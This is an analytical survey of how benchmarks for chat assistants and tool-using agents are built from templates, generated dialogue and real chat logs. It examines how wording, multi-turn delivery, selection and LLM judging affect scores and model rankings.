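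Results on a second dataset, of conversations with an in-car assistant, help explain why the added patterns lowered scores. When Ganhotra and colleagues added all the patterns, GLMP's score for putting the right names, times and places in its replies fell from 55.4 to 21.1. Adding only questions about what the assistant could do cut the score to 27.6. Adding only a pattern for closing an exchange, which appeared in almost as many dialogues, left it at 55.2. The questions about the assistant made the conversations longer and introduced names unrelated to the task, so irrelevant material probably lowered the score more than natural phrasing did.

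The experiment may also be harsher than real use. Every one of the 1,000 bAbI test dialogues received at least one extra pattern, and 981 received several, but Ganhotra and colleagues didn't measure how often real customers produce these patterns.

### One instruction over several messages

General-purpose language models have since replaced small networks like these. The larger ones cope well with mild rewording, but models from 2025 still had trouble when a request was spread over several messages. The main evidence is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

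In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. The first shard states only the aim: "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other shards add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that some melt. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.

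GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. A simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) saw all the shards and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rephrasing it. Whenever the assistant offered an answer, a program extracted and graded it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. This rule gives the assistant an advantage in sharded conversations, where it can make several attempts instead of the one it gets when it receives the whole instruction at once.

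Laban and Hayashi compared the sharded conversations with several controls. They ran every condition on four of the tasks, and the table shows two models' average scores on those four.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | All the shards in one message, as bullet points | 84.4 | 90.9 |
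| Sharded | One shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a message repeating every shard | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, with all the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Concat tests whether splitting the instructions lost information or made the wording harder. Splitting did little of either, since Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full scores across 15 models, although some smaller models dropped to between 86% and 92%. The sharded conversations reduced scores by an average of 39%, so a model that scored 90 with full instructions would typically score about 55. Every model did worse on every task, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which were among the best available at the time.

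Recap shows that the earlier conversation causes some of the drop in scores. Its last message contains everything in the Concat message, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that recap at the end of a sharded conversation than with the list at the start. The most likely cause is the model's own premature answers. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied on those solutions. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages.

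GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when 31 instructions were each split into just two shards, and splitting them into as many as eight made little further difference. But spreading a task over several messages doesn't always cause the problem. Neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because new sentences don't change the translation of old ones. The trouble seems to arise when a late detail changes the whole answer.

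To find out whether the models had lost ability or become erratic, Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times in each condition and calculated

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of ten scores, each from 0 to 100, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the score on a good run. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Aptitude fell by an average of 16% from Full to Sharded, and unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

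This split depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are scored either 0 for failure or 100 for success. On these, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that succeeds in all ten. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability, although many people would call it a loss of ability. The result does establish that the models could usually still solve the problem on some runs. This supports Laban and Hayashi's advice that users gather the requirements into one message and start a new conversation. Reducing the randomness of the model's output, a common remedy for erratic answers, helped a lot with single messages but very little with sharded ones.

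Because the user's messages are simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the assistant does in real conversations. In a manual check of several hundred conversations, errors by the simulated user or the grading tools disadvantaged the assistant in less than 2%. The simulation therefore worked as its designers intended, but the check didn't test whether it behaves like people. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse, because people misunderstand terms, give up, or never supply every detail.

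But people may also help more than this simulated user, whose job is to choose and rephrase the next shard. A person who sees "three hours" might reply that the assistant has forgotten about the melting. People may also put the crucial details in the first message. The 39% is best read as the effect of one strict way of delivering information. It also comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it may not hold for those of late 2026.

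### A travel question inside and outside a dialogue

BOULDER, the travel benchmark by Kartáč and colleagues, uses templates for a similar comparison. Each of its 800 problems has two versions. One gives the model a question and the data needed to answer it. The other places the same data and nearly the same question in a conversation between a customer and a travel assistant. The earlier messages are fixed, so there is no simulated user.

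One problem gives sunset as 19:57 and asks for the last train that arrives before then. In the standalone version, a model correctly chose the 17:59. In the dialogue version, it recommended the 19:59, gave sunset as 9:20pm, and said the train would arrive at 9:27pm, which is after even the sunset time it had given.

Kartáč and colleagues tested eight models, from the small Qwen3 4B to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven averaged between about 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the standalone problems. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored just over 0.70 because it often wrote computer code instead of answering. All eight did substantially worse in dialogue, and larger models were only modestly less affected.

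The dialogue version differs from the standalone one in several respects, so Kartáč and colleagues changed them one at a time. Spreading the standalone problem over a few messages lowered scores, and merging the customer's messages into one raised them. Removing the descriptions of search and booking tools often raised scores too, but not to the level of the standalone version. Telling a model to act as a travel assistant lowered scores for about half of the models tested, even on a standalone problem. The researchers consider the use of several messages the most important factor, which agrees with the sharding experiment.

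The models' answers suggest one way this happens. Given a problem by itself, they usually worked through it at length before answering. In dialogue they tended to give a short, conversational answer first and justify it afterwards, sometimes with invented data. Telling the models to take more time when a question needed reasoning improved some of them but left a large gap. Kartáč and colleagues describe using models that reason separately before replying as an obvious remedy, but consider them too slow and expensive for most booking services. Such models might not fully solve the problem anyway, since the two reasoning models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment deteriorated about as much as the others.

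BOULDER is a good argument for keeping templates. Its customers are clear and cooperative, and the assistant already has all the data, so nobody can attribute the failures to a vague or badly spelled request. Real conversations rarely come with a standalone version of the same task, but a program can generate hundreds of such pairs. Templates can't establish how large the effect of the dialogue format is in actual use.

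### Rewording and rewriting single questions

Other experiments don't involve conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about dialogue. But they test whether one wording of a question can represent the others, which all template benchmarks assume.

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) examines templates that researchers use to measure bias. A program fills a template sentence with male and female words, and a consistent difference in the model's output counts as gender bias. Seshadri and colleagues reworded existing templates by hand, for example by changing the tense or swapping active and passive voice, and asked language experts to vote on the results. They then compared the bias scores of models based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

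Small changes to the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" produced very different scores. With the original wording, the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. That figure rose to 66.5% with "was" and fell to 6.1% with "can be described as". A researcher could have reported a bias in either direction depending on the verb.

In tests where the model rated how positive or negative a sentence was, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about bias. Nine removed a significant bias in favour of men, one reversed it, and three produced a bias where the original template had shown none. Across the four kinds of task, changes in average bias scores ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise. RoBERTa is far smaller than today's models, so these figures are a poor guide to how biased or inconsistent current models are. But the problem with the method doesn't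 depend on the model, because a test that uses only "is" can't reveal that "was" would have led to the opposite conclusion.

When language models write test questions from scratch, the subject and instructions stay the same but the questions change. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo produce new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. The model generated eight questions for each passage, and further prompts filtered out those that broke the rules.

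One researcher judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions to be valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared human and generated material blind, and often preferred the generated version because it followed the guidelines more closely. A benchmark developer might reasonably have considered these checks sufficient.

The generated tests were easier, though. Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions where at least two of three people agreed on the answer, then gave both versions to five models.

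| Model | CondaQA, human → generated | DROP, human → generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 57.9 → 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 61.7 → 84.8 |

All the scores in the table rose, although Llama barely improved on CondaQA. Llama did worse on the generated version under a stricter measure, which required it to answer the same question correctly for four slightly different passages. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions (ρ = 1). On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first, and the rank correlation was −0.3. The samples were small (the percentages for the stricter CondaQA measure fit only 43 or 44 groups of passages), so chance may account for some of the reordering.

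Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated questions follow regular patterns or are less inventive than human ones. On CondaQA, the generated questions were also much shorter than the human ones, whereas most simulated users write longer messages than people do. Generated tests therefore don't share a single flaw that a developer could correct for. Gill and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the filters removed difficult questions along with invalid ones.

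### Being right every time

The newest experiment measures consistency in models from late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question stands alone, with no conversation around it. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture. The correct answer may change between variants, but the reasoning required should stay the same.

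Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in six tries at question $j$, and each fraction is the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct. By this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. One wrong answer can lower the score sharply. If a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly on every try and misses the fourth once in six tries, it has 23 correct answers out of 24, but its score for that family is only 5/15, or one third.

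Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from the stricter standard, which requires all 16 answers to be right. The variants were not much harder than the originals, with a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points for the 12 best models. If the answers were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions.

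Wrong answers sometimes cluster on the same version of a question for nearly every model. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced 11. The researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic and were unambiguous. Depending on which version it used, a benchmark with only one would have suggested either that models had nearly mastered the task or that most of them couldn't do it. This is the clearest evidence that a score based on one fixed wording can still mislead with current models.

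The benchmark is less informative about text chat because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. By the 16-answer measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families without pictures and 64% to 89% on families with them. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so most would probably miss at least one in a long series. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions and variants that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the benchmark can show that troublesome versions exist but not how often real users write them.

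## Tests built from recorded conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often people write requests in the forms that make models fail. Log-based tests might, because they start from messages people actually sent, but nobody can put a chat log straight into a benchmark. Builders discard most of the log, often rewrite the rest, and then have to create a scoring key, because users don't supply the right answers to their own requests. Some finished tests keep users' exact messages, while others keep only a description of how users tend to behave.

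### From chat log to test item

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) cut a million WildChat conversations down to 1,024 test tasks for *WildBench*. They first removed messages of fewer than 10 tokens or more than 3,000, conversations with more than five exchanges (which tend to drift between topics), toxic conversations and anything not in English. To remove near-duplicates, they converted each message to a vector that represents its meaning and discarded those too similar to another. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, so that one user couldn't fill the test with variations on a single project.

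GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude 3 models then rated the difficulty of every remaining task, and Lin and colleagues dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest they drew 1,500 tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's, and human reviewers removed the ones that made no sense. Lin and colleagues left the final tasks out of the public WildChat release to keep them out of models' training data.

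About a fifth of WildBench's tasks include earlier messages. In these, the model receives the recorded conversation up to the user's last message and writes only the next reply. This avoids the mismatch that arises when a user's old messages follow a new model's replies. But because the model writes only one reply, WildBench can't detect the problem Laban and Hayashi found, in which a model relies on its own premature answers.

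Each step is defensible, but the resulting requests are far from typical. They average 978 characters, about 160 words, whereas the real messages in Liu and colleagues' comparison averaged 21 words. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used only conversations with at least four user messages, and a few long pasted documents can raise an average a lot. Still, removing the shortest messages and the easiest tasks probably made the requests longer. Hard requests are good for separating strong models, but they are a poor guide to how a model will handle short, casual messages such as "4 of us, one veggie".

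Selecting prompts can also skew a test's subject matter. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, a test whose prompts come from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. An automated pipeline selected them for seven qualities of a good test question. By Lin and colleagues' count, over 57% of the 500 selected prompts were about coding and debugging. By contrast, AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple instructions that did not come from chat logs. More than half are information-seeking, and over 20 are requests for recipes.

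The choice of tasks may affect which model wins. On AlpacaEval, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the standard version with 70 billion, by 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model came 5th and the smaller one 10th. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result to its choice of tasks and to weaknesses in how it prompts its judge. The two models were about equal on WildBench's information-seeking and creative tasks, which supports the explanation based on task choice. But the two tests also grade replies differently, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to WildBench's use of real users' requests.

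Both log-based tests agree well with the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports 98.6% agreement for Arena-Hard, at $20 per evaluation. That agreement is less impressive because the prompts come from the same website as the votes. Lin and colleagues report that WildBench's head-to-head scores correlate at 0.98 with the Arena's ratings of top models, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard, but they compared only six models.

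Logs can also supply better templates. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* to test whether models favour one side when they help people write about political issues. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and used keyword rules and GPT-4 to find about 8,700 that asked for help writing about a political issue. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each message with a blank and removed any opinion about it, but left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes. One user had asked for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment and wanted it to include an insult. The template became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

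Röttger and colleagues combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues from the same logs, each phrased in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, to make 2,490,576 prompts. They ran a subset of these prompts, using 1,000 of the templates, on eight models from late 2024. When the issue was phrased neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against rather than neutral.

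Seshadri and colleagues had found that changing one verb in a template could reverse a conclusion about bias. A result based on 1,000 people's wordings is much less vulnerable to this problem. But recombination loses the connection between a subject and the way people write about it. The full set pairs every template with every issue, so it includes a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Yugoslav Wars. Removing opinions lets the researchers measure a model's default stance, but it also leaves out the stances that some users bring, as in the poem about Trump.

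Logs from people's own computers need much more processing. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from sessions with OpenClaw, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for software developers. Of 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools, 281 became test tasks. For each task, the researchers reconstructed the files the agent would need and removed private information. If a task depended on a private service, they built a stand-in or rejected the task. They don't release the raw logs.

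To check whether discarding so much data had skewed the sample, Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with all the tool-using sessions by type of task, number of user turns, tools available and number of tool calls. The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.045, where zero means identical distributions, so the sample is close to the original on these measures.

The measures don't cover wording, which changed a lot. Lv and colleagues rewrote every request as a standalone instruction, filling in whatever the user had left to context. They then counted how many of eight explicit features each instruction had, such as a named folder, a required format or a clear stopping point. RealClawBench averaged 6.4 out of 8, compared with 3.9 for SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Lv and colleagues present this as evidence that their tasks are closer to what users want. But part of the difference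 may come from the rewriting, since they also say that real requests are often implicit or underspecified. RealClawBench's tasks come from real requests, but its instructions are probably a good deal clearer than the users' original messages.

### Grading requests that have no answer key

WildBench uses an LLM judge that works from a checklist for each task. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted five to ten questions per checklist, and people then reviewed them. One user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. The checklist includes questions about whether the essay is long enough, whether its language is poetic, and whether the Indian references are there. The judge uses the answers to give the reply a score $S$ from 1 to 10, which WildBench rescales to $2(S-5)$ so that a barely acceptable reply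 gets zero.

LLM judges also tend to prefer longer replies. WildBench therefore counts a narrow win in its head-to-head comparisons as a tie if the winning reply is longer by more than a set number of characters. A limit of 500 gave the best match with human votes.

A checklist like this is based on two models' inferences about what the user wanted. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from the user's later messages instead. Its test, ExpectBench, has 12,000 WildChat conversations of 3 to 15 turns. A language model used the follow-up messages in each one to list what the user had hoped to get, with an average of 2.91 expectations per conversation.

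In one conversation, a user pasted a résumé and a job advert for a teaching post and asked for a cover letter. Over seven follow-ups, the user asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, more personality, then less excitement, "a witty joke" and a mention of having just returned to America from China. The extracted expectations include a concise letter, subtle humour and a smooth reference to the return from China. A new model receives only the original request, and the judge scores its letter against these expectations.

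GPT-4o scored highest of the six models tested, averaging 2.72 out of 5. It was also the judge, although its scores correlated strongly (0.96) with people's on a sample of 283 expectations. The other five models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what assistants can do in late 2026.

Even a good assistant would probably score low, because ExpectBench keeps only conversations in which the user's follow-ups revealed something more they wanted. It leaves out people who got what they wanted and left, so its criteria mostly describe what the original reply lacked. People also discover what they want by reading a draft. The applicant may not have known that the letter needed a joke until after reading three versions without one.

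Li and colleagues tested this by having models guess the expectations from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses per conversation, the best model covered only about 40% of them. They conclude that models have a limited understanding of what users expect. They may be right, but without results from people on the same task, it's hard to tell how many of the expectations anyone could have foreseen. The test is better evidence about which complaints are common. The largest groups of expectations were that responses be useful in practice and follow the user's requirements.

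For agents, the grader can inspect the finished work. Lv and colleagues wrote a program for each RealClawBench task that checks the final state of the files, for example whether a file exists and has the right contents. The best of 14 models solved 185 of the 281 tasks (65.8%). Grading by program is consistent and cheap, but it limits which tasks the test can include. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that needed subjective or aesthetic judgement, so they would have excluded a request to make a web page look less cluttered, for example.

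Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), at the company K-Dense, made the opposite choice in a science benchmark called *K-Bench*, which is unrelated to the mental health test of the same name. They took the opening messages of 200 random sessions with K-Dense's research agent and kept the 178 that all nine tested models ran to completion. The models received each message exactly as the user had typed it, along with any attached files. 70% of the messages had attachments.

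The median length of these requests is 96 bytes, or perhaps 16 words, in the shortest quarter and 6,217 bytes in the longest. All nine models scored lower on the longest quarter than on the shortest, but GPT-5.6 Sol dropped only 0.8 points out of 10, while Nemotron 3 Ultra dropped 3.4. Attached files had a similar effect, lowering weak models' scores by more than a point and strong models' scores by almost nothing. A test with only short, self-contained requests would therefore have understated the differences between these models.

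Because the requests have no reference answers, three LLM judges do all the grading, reading a record of each run and opening the files it produced. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of the runs fully successful, and the most lenient 48.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04 compared with 7.62 for Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it marked Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two did, both of which ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues sensibly treat the top of the ranking as unresolved.

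Some findings depend less on the choice of judge. Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The 47.9% of runs that produced no file scored 5.26 on average, compared with 6.68 for the others. A judge who read only the final message would have missed some of this.

*K-Bench* uses real messages from scientists, but it tests agents in an unrealistic situation because it discards everything after the opening message. Many opening messages are vague, so a sensible agent might reply with a question, which the scientist could have answered in the real session. In the test nobody answers, and the judges count a run as fully successful only if the user would need no follow-up. This favours agents that guess well over agents that ask. The tasks are also private and come from the traffic of the company that ran the test, so outsiders can't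 check how typical they are.

### Four correct tasks in a row

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 57 models got more than 15% of the conversations in WildToolBench right. It concludes that the real challenge for models that use software tools is the "wild nature of user behavior" and not artificially complex tasks.

Yu and colleagues identified three habits in a large collection of user logs. People put several simple requests into one message, for instance a search for popular films and a survey slide about them. They leave out information that appeared earlier in the conversation, or refer to it with a pronoun. They also switch freely between setting tasks, explaining themselves and chatting.

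The test reproduces these habits without including the logged conversations. To avoid leaking users' data, Yu and colleagues used real messages only as examples in prompts. A language model playing the user wrote an opening request and then three more, following instructions about what to leave out. Experts chose the best candidates and edited them. Another model played the assistant, and five experts corrected its tool calls to produce the scoring key.

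The first drafts were too tidy, as generated dialogue usually is. In one, a simulated user asked "What is the weather like in Beijing today?" and then repeated the full question for Shanghai. An expert changed the second message to "How about Shanghai?" Building the dataset took nine experts a month. It is best described as generated dialogue that people corrected according to patterns in logs.

WildToolBench also concentrates those patterns. Yu and colleagues report hidden information in 100% of it, compared with 15.7% of BFCL v3, an older tool-use test. A quarter of the 1,024 tasks need one tool, a quarter need several, a quarter should lead the assistant to ask for a missing detail, and a quarter need no tool. Equal shares make analysis easier, but there is no reason to expect them in real use.

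Most of the low headline figure comes from the scoring rule. Each of the 256 conversations, called sessions, has four tasks, and a session counts as correct only if all four are. If a model gets each task right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole session right with probability $p^4$. The top model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of the tasks right, and

$$0.61^4 \approx 0.14.$$

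It actually got 37 sessions right, which is 14.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other models, with all figures as percentages.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | All tasks | Sessions expected ($p^4$) | Sessions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 61.0 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| o1 | 69.5 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
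| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1 | 57.8 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 54.9 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 49.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Under this rule, a model would need to get 84% of the tasks right to pass half of the sessions. The rule is defensible, since a customer whose fourth request goes wrong may not care that the first three went well. But a session score of 14% corresponds to a task score of 61%, so it can't be compared with scores from tests that grade each task separately.

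Every model in the table also gets worse as the conversation goes on, which the four-in-a-row rule doesn't explain. If Gemini 2.0 Thinking had kept its first-task success rate of 78% on all four tasks, it would have passed about 0.78⁴, or 37%, of the sessions. It passed only 14%, and the decline after the first task accounts for the difference.

Users' habit of leaving information out is a plausible cause of that decline. The opening request can't depend on anything earlier, while Yu and colleagues designed the later ones to omit information. Of these later tasks, the hardest were those that depended on something from much earlier in the conversation, and no model got more than half of them right. But later tasks also come with a longer history to read, so comparing early and late tasks can't show how much of the decline is due to the missing information.

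Other parts of the analysis measure difficulty that has little to do with how people talk. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 95% of the tasks right when they needed no tool, 57% when they needed one, and 40% when they needed several. Of the tasks that needed several, it got 54% right when the tools could run in parallel and 17% when some had to wait for others. Planning a sequence of tool calls is hard no matter how polite or complete the request is. The tasks with a missing detail are more relevant to how people talk. The same model got 52% of these right, and models often called a tool when they should have asked a question.

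Accuracy also fell by up to 30% as the number of switches between types of task increased. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has just used a tool tends to use one again. That may be right, but sessions with few switches also contain fewer kinds of task. Unless sessions with few and many switches have the same mix of tasks, some of the drop could come from the tasks themselves.

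A matched comparison would settle much of this. Yu and colleagues had the material for one, since their experts began with tidy drafts and made them more natural. Running the models on both the full question about Shanghai and "How about Shanghai?" would show how much the omission affects performance. The published results cover only the finished version, so they show that models did badly on this collection of tasks but not how much of the failure came from realistic wording.

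The scoring key may also be too strict in places. GPT-5 got only 5.9% of the sessions right, the lowest of ten models that Yu and colleagues compared across several tests, yet it scored highest of the ten (96.7%) on a telecom version of the simulated-customer test τ²-bench. Nearly a third of its errors on WildToolBench were redundant tool calls, some of which may have been harmless lookups that a user would never notice. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the 15% ceiling doesn't apply to models from late 2026.

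### Facts that users only imply

An assistant with long-term memory also has to handle information that users imply but don't state. Someone who asks for gluten-free recipes every week, for example, has revealed something about their diet.

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that existing memory tests neglect this because their conversations are generated. Their examples include LongMemEval and LoCoMo, the set that Lee and colleagues compared with real chats. They say generated conversations are too similar to one another and the users in them state facts about themselves too plainly.

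AlpsBench uses 2,500 long conversations from WildChat, of 6 to 249 turns each. A model has to extract facts about the user, update them when new information arrives, find the relevant fact among many irrelevant ones, and use the facts in a reply. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 produced the first list of facts from each conversation, which people then checked.

In the extraction results, recall appears to differ greatly between stated and implied facts. Recall is the share of the facts on the checked list that a model found.

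| Model | Recall of direct facts | Recall of indirect facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.539 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.440 | 0.359 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.553 | 0.003 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.186 | 0.034 |

GPT-4.1-mini found more than half of the directly stated facts but almost none of the implied ones. A generated test whose users state everything plainly would have made it look as good as DeepSeek-v3.2. The gap between stated and implied facts is fairly small for the two stronger models, so implied facts seem to be a problem mainly for weaker models.

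The 0.003 figure is so low that it may partly reflect how Xiao and colleagues counted. Elsewhere they give Qwen3-max an overall recall of 0.62, higher than either of its figures in the table, so the two analyses must count or average facts differently. Models also had to label each fact as explicit or implicit. If Xiao and colleagues counted only correctly labelled facts in the split, a model that labelled everything explicit would score close to zero on implicit facts even if it had found them.

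DeepSeek-v3.2 had some advantages because it made the first list of facts and judged whether a model's answer matched the list. Its 0.002 lead in extraction is too small to mean anything under those conditions.

AlpsBench is only partly built from recorded conversations. The histories are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the questions about them and the reference answers. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, and it came first in updating. The sample isn't typical of WildChat, let alone of chatbot users in general. Xiao and colleagues chose longer conversations, limited the number in each category, and kept only users for whom DeepSeek-v3.2 had found at least one implied fact. This selection makes sense for studying implied facts, but because of it the benchmark can't show how often they matter.

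The irrelevant facts in the retrieval task are also artificial. A model has to find one useful fact among up to 1,000 irrelevant ones chosen at random. With 1,000 irrelevant facts, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 21% for a traditional keyword search. Random facts are probably easier to dismiss than closely related ones, such as a user's old address when the question is about the new one.

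Like WildToolBench, AlpsBench has no matched synthetic version. To test the claim that generated conversations are too easy, someone would have to put the same facts into a generated conversation and ask the same questions. Comparing AlpsBench scores with those on LoCoMo and LongMemEval can't test it, because those benchmarks have different users, facts and questions.

The logs did draw attention to a situation that, by Xiao and colleagues' classification, LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't test. People use chatbots for fiction and role-play, and an assistant with memory may later mistake facts about a character for facts about the user. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a middle-aged professional who once played a student and now wants help with a résumé. The table shows how often models avoided this mistake and how often they correctly used true facts about the user. The last three rows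 are memory systems, which store facts from earlier conversations and pass them to GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model or system | Used true facts | Kept role-play separate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with EverMemOS | 72% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with A-Mem | 29% | 22% |
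| GPT-4.1-mini with Mem0 | 26% | 16% |

All seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues tested were worse at separating role-play from fact than GPT-4.1-mini without a memory system. EverMemOS made the model much better at using true facts but also more likely to use fictional ones. This is probably because a stored note such as "is a student" doesn't show that it came from a story.

A model can also pass the role-play test by ignoring the user's history. Llama 4 Maverick came second of the seven models on role-play but last at using true facts, so it may have made little use of either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is more convincing because it did reasonably well on both. The trade-off can't fully explain the memory systems' poor results, since Mem0 did worse than the plain model on both.

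## Whether generated tests rank systems correctly

The main defence of generated tests is that inflated scores matter little when comparing systems, as long as the tests put the systems in nearly the right order. Builders of search tests rely on this argument. *STCALIR* (2026), which presents a test collection for Algerian legal search, describes the main goal of such collections as comparing systems reliably, ahead of scoring them accurately.

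The argument depends on unrealistic test items helping every system by about the same amount, which they may not do. Clear, detailed requests might help a weak assistant a lot and a strong one hardly at all, because the strong one can already handle vague requests. The test would then make the two look closer than they are, or even rank them in the wrong order.

### Five invented assistants

Suppose five assistants take two generated tests, and we also know how often each one succeeds with real customers.

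| Assistant | Real customers | Generated test X | Generated test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 84 |
| B | 74 | 84 | 90 |
| C | 69 | 79 | 79 |
| D | 61 | 71 | 71 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Besides Spearman's correlation, researchers often use Kendall's, which compares the systems pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that two tests put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of systems. Five assistants make ten pairs. Test X adds ten points to every score but keeps all ten pairs in the right order, so $\tau = 1$. Test Y reverses A and B, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$, and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.9. A $\tau$ of 0.8 means agreement on 90% of pairs. *EvalBuilder* (2026) uses that percentage as a separate measure called pairwise accuracy.

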